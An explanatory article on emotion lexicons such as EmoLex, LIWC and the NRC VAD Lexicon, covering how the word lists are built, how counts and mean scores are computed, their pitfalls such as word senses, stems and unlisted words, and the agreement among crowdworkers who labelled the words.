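# Emotion lexicons as measuring instruments: how the word lists are built, what they miss, and what their counts show

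## What an emotion lexicon is and how it turns text into a number

An emotion lexicon is a list of words, each labelled with the emotions people associate with it and sometimes scored for the strength of the association. Researchers use these lists to measure emotion in bodies of text too large for anyone to read, such as ten years of social media posts or several thousand novels. A program looks up every word of the text in the list and reduces the matches to a number, such as the percentage of words labelled "anger". The method dates back to the 1960s and is still popular well beyond computer science. Mohammad (2022), in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, attributes this partly to results that are easy to interpret and an analysis that needs little programming skill and little energy. Saif Mohammad works at the National Research Council of Canada (NRC) and has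 built several widely used lists.

Some words on a list denote, or name, an emotion, as *dejected* denotes sadness. Others only connote one, as *failure* does because people associate it with sadness. Many lexicons include both kinds. In the entries Mohammad (2020) gives in *Sentiment Analysis*, *delighted* has the label joy, *death* has sadness, *shout* has anger, and *furniture* has none. A word can have several labels.

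### From text to number

The program first splits the text into tokens. A token is one occurrence of a word, whereas a type is a distinct word, so "the dog chased the cat" contains five tokens and four types. The program then looks up each token in the list. Most lists contain mainly dictionary forms, so it may have to change *cried* to *cry* first to find a match. A plain lookup also ignores word senses, which are a word's different meanings. In Mohammad's example, a mother who hugs her daughter and a pipeline that hugs a state border both match the same entry for *hug*.

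What happens next depends on the list. If it only sorts words into emotion categories, meaning named emotions such as anger or joy, the usual measure is the share of tokens that fall in a category:

percentage = 100 × k / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and k is the number of those tokens on that category's list. *How It Works*, the guide to the widely used word-counting program LIWC, gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words, which comes to 5.0%.

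If the list gives each word a score, the usual measure is the mean score of the matched tokens:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

M is the number of tokens that have a score, and s₁ to s_M are those scores. A word that occurs three times enters the sum three times.

The percentage measures how densely emotion words occur in a text, but it counts every match equally, so *annoyed* raises an anger count as much as *furious* does. A mean of anger scores distinguishes the two words but ignores density. If *furious* is the only anger word in a 2,000-word letter, the mean is the same whether it appears once or in every line.

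### Categories and scales

The builders of an emotion lexicon must first choose which emotions to label. One tradition in psychology starts from a small set of basic emotions. Paul Ekman proposed six: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged the eight in opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, and anticipation and surprise. Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, used Plutchik's eight, partly because most of Ekman's six are negative. They did not argue that the eight are more fundamental than any other set. They also chose a small set because labelling words for hundreds of emotions is expensive and hard on the people who do it. Some studies put the number of emotion categories at 500 to 600, according to Mohammad (2026), in *Mapping the Emotional and Social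 Dimensions of Language*.

The theory of basic emotions holds that some emotions are universal and that each has a fixed facial expression. It has fared badly, and critics, most prominently Lisa Feldman Barrett, dispute both claims. An emotion lexicon doesn't depend on the theory, because people talk about their feelings in words like *anger* and *fear* however the underlying psychology turns out. Mohammad makes this argument in *Best Practices* and adds that researchers should not call the categories "basic" unless they accept the theory.

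The other tradition places words on scales. In the 1950s Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words between opposites such as good and bad or strong and weak, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions in many ratings. They found three main ones. James Russell later found much the same three for emotion words, and his names for them are the ones now in use:

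- Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant. *Banquet* is higher than *funeral*.
- Arousal runs from calm to active. *Nervous* is higher than *lazy*.
- Dominance runs from controlled to in control. *Fight* is higher than *delicate*.

The examples come from *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025). Its instructions to raters also show that the scales can vary separately, since a flower petal is positive but weak and a tyrant is negative but strong. On this view, anger and fear are points in a three-dimensional space. Both are unpleasant and active, and they differ mainly in dominance. The scales are only approximately independent. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) describes a V-shaped relation in which arousal tends to be high when valence is either very pleasant or very unpleasant.

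### The main lexicons

Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, sort emotion lexicons into those that count words, those that weight them, and those that add rules.

The General Inquirer, which Philip Stone and colleagues published in 1966, counts the words in a text that fall into each of its categories. It assigns 11,788 words to 182 categories, including positive, negative, pleasure and pain. It was designed to analyze text content in general, including emotion.

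LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), developed by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues, is a program with its own word lists. The current version has more than 100 lists, covering social and cognitive matters as well as emotion, and reports the matches for each list as a percentage of all words in the text. The categories nest, so every anger word also counts as a negative emotion word.

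Mohammad and Turney built the NRC Emotion Lexicon, or EmoLex, from the answers of online workers. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* gives its size as 14,182 words. Each word is marked 0 or 1 for each of Plutchik's eight emotions and for positive and negative sentiment.

The weighted lists are modeled on ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999. It contains ratings of 1,034 words for valence, arousal and dominance on a scale from 1 to 9. According to *Emosaic* (2020), the raters used pictograms of a figure in different emotional states. Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues extended the approach to 13,915 words in 2013. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) reports that *happiness* and *vacation* score about 8.5 for valence in their ratings, and that *gun* and *insanity* are among the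 words with the highest arousal. The 2025 version of the NRC VAD Lexicon (VAD stands for valence, arousal and dominance) has 55,001 entries with scores from −1 to 1. About 10,000 of these are multiword expressions, which are common phrases.

VADER starts from a weighted word list and then adjusts the scores by rule, so that *hardly annoyed* scores weaker than *very annoyed!* Its best-known output, the compound score, is a sum of word scores scaled to fall between −1 and 1. The sum grows with the length of the text, so the score is nearly useless for long documents. Munin and colleagues found a compound score of exactly 1 in 99.2% of their conversation transcripts, which were roughly 2,800 words each, and in 4.7% of spoken stories of about 480 words. For the long transcripts, they instead used VADER's positive score minus its negative score.

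### A passage scored two ways

The following invented passage has 40 tokens and 34 types:

> After the funeral we walked to my aunt's garden for a banquet. There was music, warm bread and sunshine, and the children played with a puppy. My grandfather cried. I felt lonely, but the friends around the table were kind.

Suppose a small lexicon lists three of this passage's words under sadness (*funeral*, *cry* and *lonely*) and one under joy (*sunshine*). Sadness words then outnumber joy words three to one.

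Suppose the lexicon also has valence scores, from −1 to 1, for fourteen of the tokens. Two are real. *Training A Small Emotional Vision Language Model for Visual Art Comprehension* (2024) reports 0.53 for *banquet* and −0.854 for *funeral* from the NRC VAD Lexicon. The other twelve are made up: *lonely* −0.8, *cried* −0.7, *bread* 0.4, *warm* and *children* 0.5, *garden* and *played* 0.6, *music* and *puppy* 0.7, and *sunshine*, *friends* and *kind* 0.8. All fourteen scores add up to 4.58.

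| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness words | 3 / 40 | 7.5% |
| Joy words | 1 / 40 | 2.5% |
| Mean valence, ignoring unlisted words | 4.58 / 14 | 0.33 |
| Mean valence, treating unlisted words as neutral | 4.58 / 40 | 0.11 |

The passage is sad by the category count and pleasant by mean valence, and both calculations are correct. The words *garden*, *bread* and *puppy* are not on this joy list, but they are pleasant enough to raise the mean. A longer joy list that included *music* and *friends* would have narrowed or closed the gap, so the result depends on the list as well as the formula. The result also rests on very little text, and the LIWC guide advises some scepticism about anything shorter than 25 to 50 words.

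The last two rows of the table differ only in what happens to the 26 tokens without a score. Ignoring them gives the average over matched tokens, V. Giving each of them the neutral score c instead produces

mean with neutral words = c + (M / N) × (V − c)

which pulls the result towards neutral, and pulls harder the fewer words the list contains. This can reverse a comparison. Take two texts of 100 tokens, one with 10 matches that average 0.6 and another with 40 matches that average 0.3. If the program ignores unlisted words, the first text is more pleasant, at 0.6 against 0.3. If it scores them as 0, the second is, at 0.12 against 0.06.

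Some researchers score unlisted words as zero, and others ignore them. The paper on visual art scores every unlisted word as zero on all three scales. Mohammad notes in *Best Practices* that ignoring such words has an advantage, because the analyst need not assume that they are neutral and their number no longer affects the result. Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, tried both treatments on English tweets, reviews and text messages and found that neither was clearly better. This is probably because the share of matched words varies little within one kind of text, so the mean over all words is close to a fixed multiple of the mean over matched words. That explanation does not extend to comparisons between different kinds of text, such as tweets and medical notes.

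When neutral scores are filled in for words missing from the lexicon, the neutral value c must match the lexicon's scale. It is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 and 5 on ANEW's scale from 1 to 9. The first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon ran from 0 to 1, so its neutral value is 0.5. Zero is the score of the most negative word on that list, and giving it to missing words would make ordinary prose score as far too negative.

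Even when calculated correctly, a mean valence of 0.33 is hard to interpret on its own, because the scores rank words relative to one another and their absolute values usually have no meaning. The analyst can also widen the differences between texts by removing words with scores near zero from the list. Comparing texts is therefore safer than interpreting a single value, provided that the list and the formula stay fixed.

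### Terms for judging a measurement

Precision and recall describe how well a program finds individual passages that express an emotion. Suppose readers judge 100 out of 1,000 posts to be angry, and a program flags 80 posts, 60 of which are among those 100. Precision is the share of flagged passages that express the emotion, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of passages expressing the emotion that the program flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%.

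A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The lookup is reliable because the same list and text always yield the same number. The scores on the list could vary, however, because they are computed from ratings. Mohammad tested the valence scores in the 2025 lexicon by randomly splitting each word's ratings into two halves and computing a score from each half. Over 1,000 splits, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

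A measure is valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee this. For example, if a lexicon lists *sorry* under sadness, a call centre whose staff apologise all day would get a high sadness score every week, but the score would mostly measure politeness.

### Words used, emotion perceived, emotion felt

The validity of an emotion lexicon depends on what its counts are meant to measure. They might measure at least three things: how many emotion words a text contains, what emotion a reader perceives in it, or what the writer felt.

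The first is nearly a matter of definition, and the three words from the sadness list in the funeral passage are enough to establish it. Finding out whether the passage strikes people as sad requires asking readers, and their answers may differ. Mohammad points out that supporters of rival teams react differently to the same sentence. The passage is invented, so the loneliness in it doesn't show that the writer felt lonely.

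Real texts also separate the three. In *Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad imagines a speaker, Sarah, who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but Sarah may just be reporting it as a newsreader. In another example, Drew reports that Jamie could not stop gushing about a television episode. The enthusiasm is Jamie's, but a lexicon cannot assign it to anyone.

Developers of emotion lexicons disagree about what word counts show about a person's feelings. According to the LIWC guide, someone who uses many words like *happy*, *excited* and *elated* is probably happy, and the words allow a reliable estimate of that person's current emotional state. In *Best Practices*, Mohammad tells researchers not to claim that a lexicon can determine a person's emotional state from an utterance. He recommends writing that the use of anger words grew by 20%, rather than that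 anger did. He allows that a marked rise in anger words probably means that anger rose, but says it gives no evidence that the rise was 20%. His wording is the safer default because it reports only what the program counted. The LIWC guide's stronger claim could hold for some kinds of writing, but it needs evidence from outside the text, such as the writers' own reports of how they felt.

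## Which words belong on the list

The funeral passage had three sadness words and only one joy word, partly because the joy list lacked *music* and *friends*. Whether those two belong on the list depends on what counts as an emotion word. Some lexicon builders include only words that name an emotion, while others include any word that people associate with one, which can include *shark* and *party*.

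### What makes a word an emotion word

In *Disentangling The Affective Lexicon*, Ortony and Clore (1981) note that social psychologists and personality theorists often rely on lists of words to study traits and emotions. A list that includes *angry*, *sleepy* and *neglected* mixes an emotion with a bodily state and a description of how other people behave, so the researcher's findings are partly about sleep and neglect.

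In *The Referential Structure of the Affective Lexicon*, Ortony, Clore and Foss (1987) took about 500 words from the literature on emotion and asked what kind of condition each one refers to. On their analysis, the best emotion words refer to an internal, mental condition. *Hungry* fails this test because hunger is bodily, and *abandoned* fails because it describes what somebody else has done. The condition must also be a clear case of a state, something a person is in for a while, which counts against words for lasting traits. Finally, the word must refer mainly to feeling. *Confused* describes a mental state, but mainly the state of someone's thinking. A word that fails on one of these points is a poor example of an emotion word, or no example at all. Ortony, Clore and Foss did not conclude from these gradations that emotion is too vague to define.

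Their work also supplies a quick test, which is to put the word after *feeling* and then after *being*, and ask each time whether the phrase names an emotion. Feeling angry and being angry are both emotions. Feeling abandoned is one too, but being abandoned isn't, because a child left at a railway station is abandoned whatever the child feels. The test needs the second phrase because *feel* can make other words sound like emotions, as in "I feel *ignored*", "I feel *cheated*" and "I feel *trapped*". In a companion study, the same three researchers had people rate words in both phrases, and the pattern of the two ratings helped to separate emotion words from the rest.

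*The Language of Emotions* (Johnson-Laird and Oatley, 1989) starts from a theory of what emotions are. It recognises five basic emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust) and holds that a person can feel any of them without knowing why. "I feel sad, but I don't know why" is a normal remark, whereas "I feel remorse, but I have no idea what about" is odd, because remorse includes a judgement about something one has done. On this view, the words for basic emotions can't be defined in simpler terms. Every other emotion word should break down into a basic emotion plus something more, such as a cause (*glad*), a person it is directed at (*love*), a goal (*desire*) or a thought about oneself (*remorse*). The paper sorts 590 English words in this way. Such an analysis would suit a lexicon builder well, because each definition would already contain the word's category.

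One objection concerns mixed emotions. The theory allows only one emotional state at a time, so Johnson-Laird and Oatley defined words for mixed emotions with "or". *Bittersweet* would then mean happy or sad, perhaps in quick alternation, but most people who call a farewell bittersweet seem to mean both at once. In two experiments reported in *Conjunction in the Language of Emotions*, Jones and Martin compared the "or" definitions with "and" definitions, which the theory rules out. A lexicon that lists *bittersweet* under both joy and sadness adds one to each count, which implicitly treats the word as meaning happy and sad.

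Another objection is that some emotions may not contain a basic one. If guilt is a kind of sadness, nobody should think it possible to feel guilty without feeling sad. In *On Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory of emotion and hierarchical structures*, Reisenzein (1995) took samples of German emotion words and asked participants how likely someone who has each emotion is to feel each basic emotion as well, and whether a person could have the emotion without any of the basic ones. Any emotion that people think can occur without a basic one is a problem for the scheme. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka objected that the five basic terms are English words, and that other languages divide emotions differently. Polish, for instance, has no exact equivalent of *disgust*.

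The comparison of *feeling* and *being* is the more useful of the two approaches for building a list, because it requires no agreement about which emotions are basic. However, it suits adjectives, and a builder has to rephrase nouns such as *grief* and verbs such as *dread* before applying it. A list that kept only adjectives could be lopsided, since *EmCat-Eng*, a catalogue of 1,759 basic emotion terms in English, reports that the language tends to express negative emotions as verbs and positive ones as nouns.

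### Hard cases

Applying the two frames to some awkward words gives results like these. *Angry* is there for comparison.

| Word | Is feeling it an emotion? | Is being it an emotion? | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *angry* | yes | yes | an emotion |
| *abandoned* | yes | no | what someone else did |
| *surprised* | disputed | disputed | a reaction to the unexpected |
| *hungry* | no | no | a bodily state |
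| *greedy* | doubtful | no | a desire or a trait |
| *lazy* | doubtful | no | a trait or a way of behaving |
| *party*, *shark* | the phrase makes no sense | the phrase makes no sense | an event, an animal |

*Abandoned* passes the test after *feel* but fails it elsewhere, and a program that looks up single words can't tell these uses apart. It will miss "I felt abandoned" if the word is left off the list, and count phrases like "an abandoned warehouse" as sadness if the word is included. One solution is to list the phrases *feel abandoned* and *felt abandoned* instead of the single word.

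Theorists have long disagreed about whether *surprised* names an emotion. Ekman and Plutchik both count surprise among their basic emotions, so many category lexicons have a surprise list. Ortony, Clore and Collins argued in 1988, as Mohammad recounts in *Sentiment Analysis*, that emotions are always positive or negative. A person can be surprised that the local buses are now green without caring either way, so on their view surprise by itself is not an emotion. For EmoLex, Mohammad and Turney had online workers label words from an older surprise list. The workers marked 57% of these words as positive, 26% as negative and about a fifth as neither. Surprise words are therefore usually positive or negative, but too many are positive for a researcher to add the whole list to a total of negative emotion.

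*Greedy* describes what someone wants and often what someone is generally like, so it does badly on Ortony, Clore and Foss's criteria. But it could fit Johnson-Laird and Oatley's class of emotional goals, which includes words such as *desire*. *Lazy* has a weaker case on both accounts, though it can still be useful in a lexicon of arousal because it marks the calm end of the scale.

*Party* and *shark* fail every version of the test. Neither word names a feeling, but people associate parties with pleasure and sharks with fear. The main decision in building a lexicon is whether such an association is enough to include a word.

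### Narrow lists and broad lists

A narrow list contains only words that denote an emotion, whereas a broad list adds words that connote one. In Mohammad's examples for anger, the narrow list would include *anger* and *rage*, and the broad list would add *negligence*, *fight* and *betrayal*.

Researchers can build a narrow list by asking people which words name emotions. In 1987 the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues had 112 students rate how readily they would call each of 213 words an emotion, and used the ratings to choose 135 words for further study. *EmCat-Eng* is a longer narrow list. Narrow lists are also useful when researchers need names for emotions but have no text to score, as with the 171 emotion words used in research on the language model Claude.

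EmoLex deliberately includes words that only suggest an emotion as well as words that name one. After the questions about associations, its builders asked the workers whether each word was itself an emotion, giving the example that love is an emotion, whereas a shark is only associated with one. The workers judged that 826 of the 8,883 terms (9.3%) refer directly to an emotion, and they associated 54% of the terms, about 4,800, with at least one of the eight emotions. EmoLex therefore includes nearly five words that only suggest an emotion for every word that names one. The 9.3% is probably high for English as a whole, because 595 of the terms came from a lexicon of emotion words.

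Many ordinary words have emotional associations. The General Inquirer had classed several thousand of the words as neither positive nor negative, but the EmoLex workers associated 36% of those with some emotion. They also associated a handful of terms, including *gloat*, *surprised* and *credit card*, with both anger and joy. The associations with *credit card* are understandable, but a bank's terms and conditions use the phrase many times without expressing either emotion.

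A broad list therefore measures the subject of a text as well as its feeling. A coroner's report full of *death* and *injury* scores high for sadness and fear even if nobody in it expresses either. This is a fault in a study of which emotions people say they have, but it matters less in a study of the mood of novels. A death helps make a chapter sad, and a narrow list would miss most of the ways an author affects readers without naming a feeling. Connotations are also less stable than meanings. Mohammad notes that people in some parts of the world see *dating* and *alcohol* as much more negative than people elsewhere do.

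LIWC-22, the current version of LIWC, counts emotion words both on their own and together with words of approval and disapproval. In earlier versions, the categories called positive emotion and negative emotion contained many words of both kinds. The broad categories are now called positive tone and negative tone. They have 1,020 and 1,530 entries and include words such as *new* and *wrong*. Positive emotion and negative emotion have shrunk to 337 and 618 entries, and the negative category includes separate lists for anxiety, anger and sadness. Calling a proof wrong now raises the count for negative tone but not for negative emotion. Positive tone is closer to what "positive emotion" covered in older studies, so it is the better category for comparing new results with them.

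Even the smaller LIWC lists are broader than Ortony, Clore and Foss's test allows. They include words that strongly imply an emotion, such as *crying*, and the negative emotion list includes *tired*, which fails the test for the same reason as *hungry*. *Good* and *bad* count as emotion words as well as tone words. This works for "I feel good" but miscounts phrases like "a good harvest", which are very common. Researchers who report a LIWC-22 emotion score should still read the list used to calculate it.

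Lexicons of valence, arousal and dominance can include any word, because any word can be scored on those scales. *Furniture*, for example, can be listed with a valence near zero. But an analyst who wants to count "positive words" still has to decide which words qualify, by choosing the score at which a word becomes positive.

### Finding the candidates

The oldest method is for experts to think of words themselves. LIWC's developers first drew emotion words from psychological questionnaires, Roget's Thesaurus and dictionaries, and groups of three to six judges then brainstormed additions.

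People are worse at choosing keywords than they expect. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly undergraduates studying politics at a selective college, to list keywords that would find social media posts on a topic without bringing in unrelated ones. The topics were Obamacare (the US health care law) and the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The median participant listed 8 keywords for Obamacare and 7 for the bombing, and no two participants produced the same list. Together they listed 149 different keywords for Obamacare, 66% of which came from only one person. For the bombing, the share was 59%.

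A typical participant recalled about a twentieth of the words that the group found. Emotion words may be easier to recall than keywords for a news event, since everyone has used them from childhood. But two researchers who each listed thirty anger words from memory would still produce different lists and get different counts. King and colleagues add that people are much better at recognising a suitable keyword than at recalling one. This suggests using a mechanical rule to collect candidate words and having people only judge them. Most of the large lexicons are built this way.

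A thesaurus is one source of words, because its compilers have grouped them by meaning. For the first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon, Mohammad took 520 words from the categories in Roget's that correspond to Plutchik's eight emotions. This method finds words that people are unlikely to think of unprompted, but few that only connote an emotion. For example, *shark* may suggest fear, but a thesaurus lists it with other fish.

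For a broad list, the builder needs ordinary vocabulary, and frequency is the usual way to choose it. Mohammad and Turney began with the Macquarie Thesaurus, which has over 57,000 common English words and more than 40,000 phrases. They looked up how often each occurs in a huge collection of word counts published by Google. From each of four parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) they took the 200 most frequent single words and the 200 most frequent two-word phrases, and then added words from two older lexicons. They treated each thesaurus category in which a word appears as one of its senses and set a limit on the number of senses:

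| Source | Most senses allowed | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent single words | 1 | 800 |
| Frequent two-word phrases | 1 | 787 |
| WordNet-Affect | 2 | 640 |
| General Inquirer | 3 | 8,132 |
| All sources, without duplicates | | 10,170 |

Each entry in this lexicon is a word in one of its senses, so a word with two senses can appear twice. There are fewer than 800 phrases because only 187 adverb phrases met the conditions. Of the 10,170 entries, 8,883 remained after checks on the workers' answers. Most researchers now use a later, larger version, which takes its words from Roget's Thesaurus.

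As a precaution, Mohammad and Turney limited how many senses a word could have. They started with single-sense words and added more ambiguous ones as they came to trust the workers' answers. But the most common words in a language tend to have the most senses, so the limits exclude words that appear often in real text, some of them emotional. The table also shows that frequency affected this first version less than the method might suggest. Four fifths of the entries came from the General Inquirer, so the selection largely reflects what Philip Stone's team thought worth classifying in the 1960s.

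### Spreading labels to synonyms

WordNet-Affect, which supplied 640 of those entries, was built differently. Carlo Strapparava and Alessandro Valitutti, who published it in 2004, labeled the emotions of a few seed words by hand. They then gave each seed's label to all its synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. The method is quick, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that synonyms share an emotion. The second, which is less safe, is that a word that shares one meaning with the seed will usually have that meaning in a text.

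WordNet groups *annoy* with *irritate*, *rile* and *vex*, but also with *gravel*, *rag* and *devil*, which can mean "annoy" as verbs, though hardly anyone uses them that way. If a lexicon includes the whole set, a program that ignores word sense will count *gravel* in a report on road surfaces as an anger word.

The EmoLex workers provide a check on the method, because they labelled these words without seeing WordNet-Affect's labels. The figures give the share of words on each WordNet-Affect list that the workers connected with the same emotion:

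| WordNet-Affect list | Workers agree |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 94% |
| Disgust | 94% |
| Anger | 83% |
| Joy | 78% |
| Fear | 74% |
| Surprise | 66% |

The agreement is good for sadness and disgust, although the disgust figure rests on only 34 words. For fear, about a quarter of the words fail the check. Mohammad and Turney list *gravel*, *baffled* and *pesky* among the supposed anger words that the workers did not connect with anger. *Baffled* and *pesky* are closer to anger, and a builder could reasonably keep them in a list of mild irritation. *Gravel* is an error that a person reading the list would quickly catch. The figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Mohammad and Turney had already excluded words with more than two senses, which are the most likely to be mislabeled.

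### Words that most people know

By 2025 the NRC VAD Lexicon had grown too large for brainstorming or seed words to help much. Its first version had combined existing lists: all of EmoLex, ANEW and Warriner and colleagues' ratings, 4,206 positive and negative words from the General Inquirer, and the 520 from Roget's. About 1,000 more terms came from tweets with hashtags such as #anger or #sadness. The tweets added emoticons, which no thesaurus lists. Tweets can also supply the creative spellings (*happeee*) and abbreviations (*lmao*) that Mohammad calls typical of social media.

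Together, these sources have about 34,700 entries but only about 20,000 different terms. The lexicons overlap so much partly because later builders took words from earlier lists. EmoLex likewise took words from the General Inquirer, and the VAD lists took words from EmoLex. So when two of these lexicons lack the same word, the second omission is weak evidence that the word doesn't matter.

For the second version, Mohammad chose new words by familiarity. An earlier project had asked people which of 62,000 English words they knew, and he took those that at least 70% of respondents recognised. After he removed common names of people and cities, nearly 25,000 new words remained. From a separate collection of 62,000 multiword expressions, he took those that occur most often in film and television subtitles.

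Familiarity and frequency select different words. Almost everyone knows *toadstool*, but hardly anyone writes it in a given year. A familiarity threshold keeps such words, which a frequency threshold would drop. This makes the list longer but adds few matches in an average text. The extra words are more useful in unusual texts, such as children's books or nature writing, where words that are rare overall may be common. A familiarity threshold also helps keep out words that the raters have never met, since their ratings would be guesses. However, it leaves out slang, new coinages and the vocabulary of small communities, which most people don't know.

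*EmCat-Eng* reports that English has more words for negative emotions than for positive ones, but that people use the positive ones more often. A complete list of emotion names will therefore have more negative entries, but they won't necessarily produce more matches in a text.

### Stems and wildcards

A list of dictionary forms misses related words unless the builder adds each one. Many lexicons, including LIWC, avoid this work by using stems. A stem is the beginning of a word followed by a wildcard, usually an asterisk, that stands for any ending. The entry *irritat\** matches *irritate*, *irritates*, *irritated*, *irritating*, *irritatingly* and *irritation*. Reducing words to their dictionary form would turn *irritated* into *irritate* but leave the noun *irritation* as a separate word. Because one stem can replace half a dozen entries, the number of entries in LIWC is not comparable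 with the number of words in EmoLex.

*Irritat\** is a good stem because it is long and few unrelated words begin with it, but it misses *irritable* and *irritability*. Shortening it to *irrita\** adds both words, but it also adds *irritant*, which mostly appears in writing about chemicals and skin.

Short stems produce false matches much more often. *Sad\** is meant for *sadder*, *sadly* and *sadness*, but it also matches *saddle* and *Saddam*. *Mad\** matches *madam*, *Madrid* and *made*, which is one of the most common verb forms in English. Suppose a diary contains *mad* twice and *made* twelve times. Twelve of the stem's fourteen matches are false, so its precision is 14%. Comparing two diaries doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between their scores would depend mainly on how often each writer used *made*.

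Some stems also match words for the opposite feeling. *Hope\** matches *hopeless*, *joy\** matches *joyless*, and *fear\** matches *fearless*. The stem *happ\** matches playful spellings such as *happeee* that a dictionary form would miss, but it also counts *happen*, *happened* and *happening* as joy.

These errors are easy to find before they affect the results. The researcher can run each stem against the corpus and list the distinct words it matches, with the most frequent first. For *mad\**, the unwanted word *made* will be at or near the top. The researcher can then replace the stem with full words (*mad*, *madder*, *maddening*) or keep it and exclude the unwanted words by name. Each new corpus needs its own check because the unwanted words change with the subject. *Sad\** may do little harm in a collection of love letters, but in a riding magazine most of its matches would be words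 like *saddle*.

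## How words are given their emotion scores

Most large lexicons get their emotion scores from online workers, who judge one word at a time for a few cents. Some builders instead compute the scores from word statistics or generate them with a language model, then check the results against human ratings.

### The EmoLex questionnaire

Mohammad and Turney asked five people to judge each of their 10,170 terms, where a term is a word or phrase paired with one of its meanings. They recruited the judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each judgment took about a minute and paid four cents, or about $2.40 an hour, and the whole project cost about $2,100.

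Each job began with a synonym question. For *startle*, the worker chose the closest word from *automobile*, *shake*, *honesty* and *entertain*. A program generated these questions from the thesaurus, using the heading of the word's own category as the right answer and three random headings as wrong ones. The right answer showed the worker which sense to judge, without a long definition. This matters for a word like *shout*, which has a different feeling in a scolding than in "Give me a shout if you need any help." The question also helped catch people who didn't know the word or clicked at random, since a guess is wrong three times out of four.

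The worker then rated the word for positive feeling, negative feeling and each of Plutchik's eight emotions, choosing whether it was not, weakly, moderately or strongly associated with each. Mohammad and Turney gave two example words for each emotion, such as *failure* and *heartbreak* for sadness, and relied on people's intuition instead of defining the emotions.

This produced 50,850 sets of answers, which they filtered in several steps:

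- They discarded 2,666 sets with an unanswered question.
- For 1,045 terms, at least three of the five workers rejected the thesaurus's synonym. Mohammad and Turney blamed the question and dropped the term.
- They discarded any other set with a wrong synonym, and all the work of anyone who got more than a third of the synonyms wrong.
- They removed 111 workers whose rate of agreement with the majority was more than two standard deviations from the average.

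They kept the 8,883 terms that still had at least three valid sets of answers. Bad synonym questions therefore account for most of the 1,287 lost terms. The last filter is more debatable, because it can remove people for disagreeing. Some of the 111 people removed were surely careless, but others may have had sincere but unusual associations, and removing them all probably raised the agreement figures. Most of the remaining answers also came from a small group, with about 300 of the 2,216 workers supplying more than 33,000 of the 38,726 sets.

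Finally, Mohammad and Turney reduced the four levels to two. They counted "not" and "weakly" as no (0) and "moderately" and "strongly" as yes (1), then gave each word the majority label. Suppose five people rate a word's association with anger as not, weakly, weakly, moderately and strongly. The word gets a 0. If one "weakly" had been "moderately", it would have got a 1, the same label as a word that all five rated as strongly associated with anger.

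### How far the workers agreed

When the answers were reduced to yes or no, all five workers agreed in 61.0% of cases and at least four agreed in 84.7%. On the original four-level scale, all five agreed in only 32.6%.

The 61% figure looks better than it is, because most words have no connection with most emotions. Workers who said no to everything would agree perfectly. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

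κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of answer pairs that match. Pₑ is the share that would match if people answered at random but said yes as often as they really did. If the share of yes answers is p, then Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is lower when a category is rare, even if workers agree just as often. Suppose 88% of pairs of answers match. If half of all answers are yes, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.76. If only a tenth are yes, Pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.33. With a rare emotion, nearly all the matches are noes, which chance alone would mostly produce. That leaves only 18 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and disagreements over a few words remove 12 of them.

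EmoLex's average kappa is 0.29, which the usual rule of thumb calls "fair". The emotions differ a great deal:

| Emotion | Terms given the label | All five agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13% | 67.2% | 0.39 |
| Sadness | 12% | 66.9% | 0.39 |
| Joy | 16% | 61.0% | 0.36 |
| Fear | 14% | 59.7% | 0.32 |
| Disgust | 10% | 68.1% | 0.31 |
| Trust | 16% | 50.7% | 0.24 |
| Surprise | 6% | 66.2% | 0.18 |
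| Anticipation | 12% | 48.4% | 0.14 |

Mohammad and Turney note that kappa may understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. This could reasonably explain the low kappa for surprise, which has the fewest words and high raw agreement. It doesn't explain the low kappa for anticipation, because anticipation and sadness each apply to 12% of the terms, yet their kappas are 0.14 and 0.39. People do disagree about which words suggest anticipation and, to a lesser degree, trust.

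These weaker categories can produce many matches. Mohammad (2013), in *From Once Upon a Time to Happily Ever After*, ran a later version of the lexicon over 292 English novels and found about twice as many trust words as anger words. The largest category in a chart of all eight emotions can therefore be one that the raters found hard to judge. Raters agreed much better on whether a word is negative at all, with a kappa of 0.62. The kappa for positive words was 0.45, perhaps because the line between pleasant and neutral is less clear.

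### "Evokes" or "is associated with"

Mohammad and Turney first tested two wordings of the question on about 2,100 terms. They asked workers either whether a word *evokes* an emotion or whether it is *associated with* one. All five workers gave the same answer in 55.8% of cases with "evokes" and 61.0% with "associated with", so the main round used "associated with". Agreement rose most for anticipation (34.8% to 49.6%) and surprise (54.0% to 67.3%). For fear and sadness, agreement was slightly higher with "evokes".

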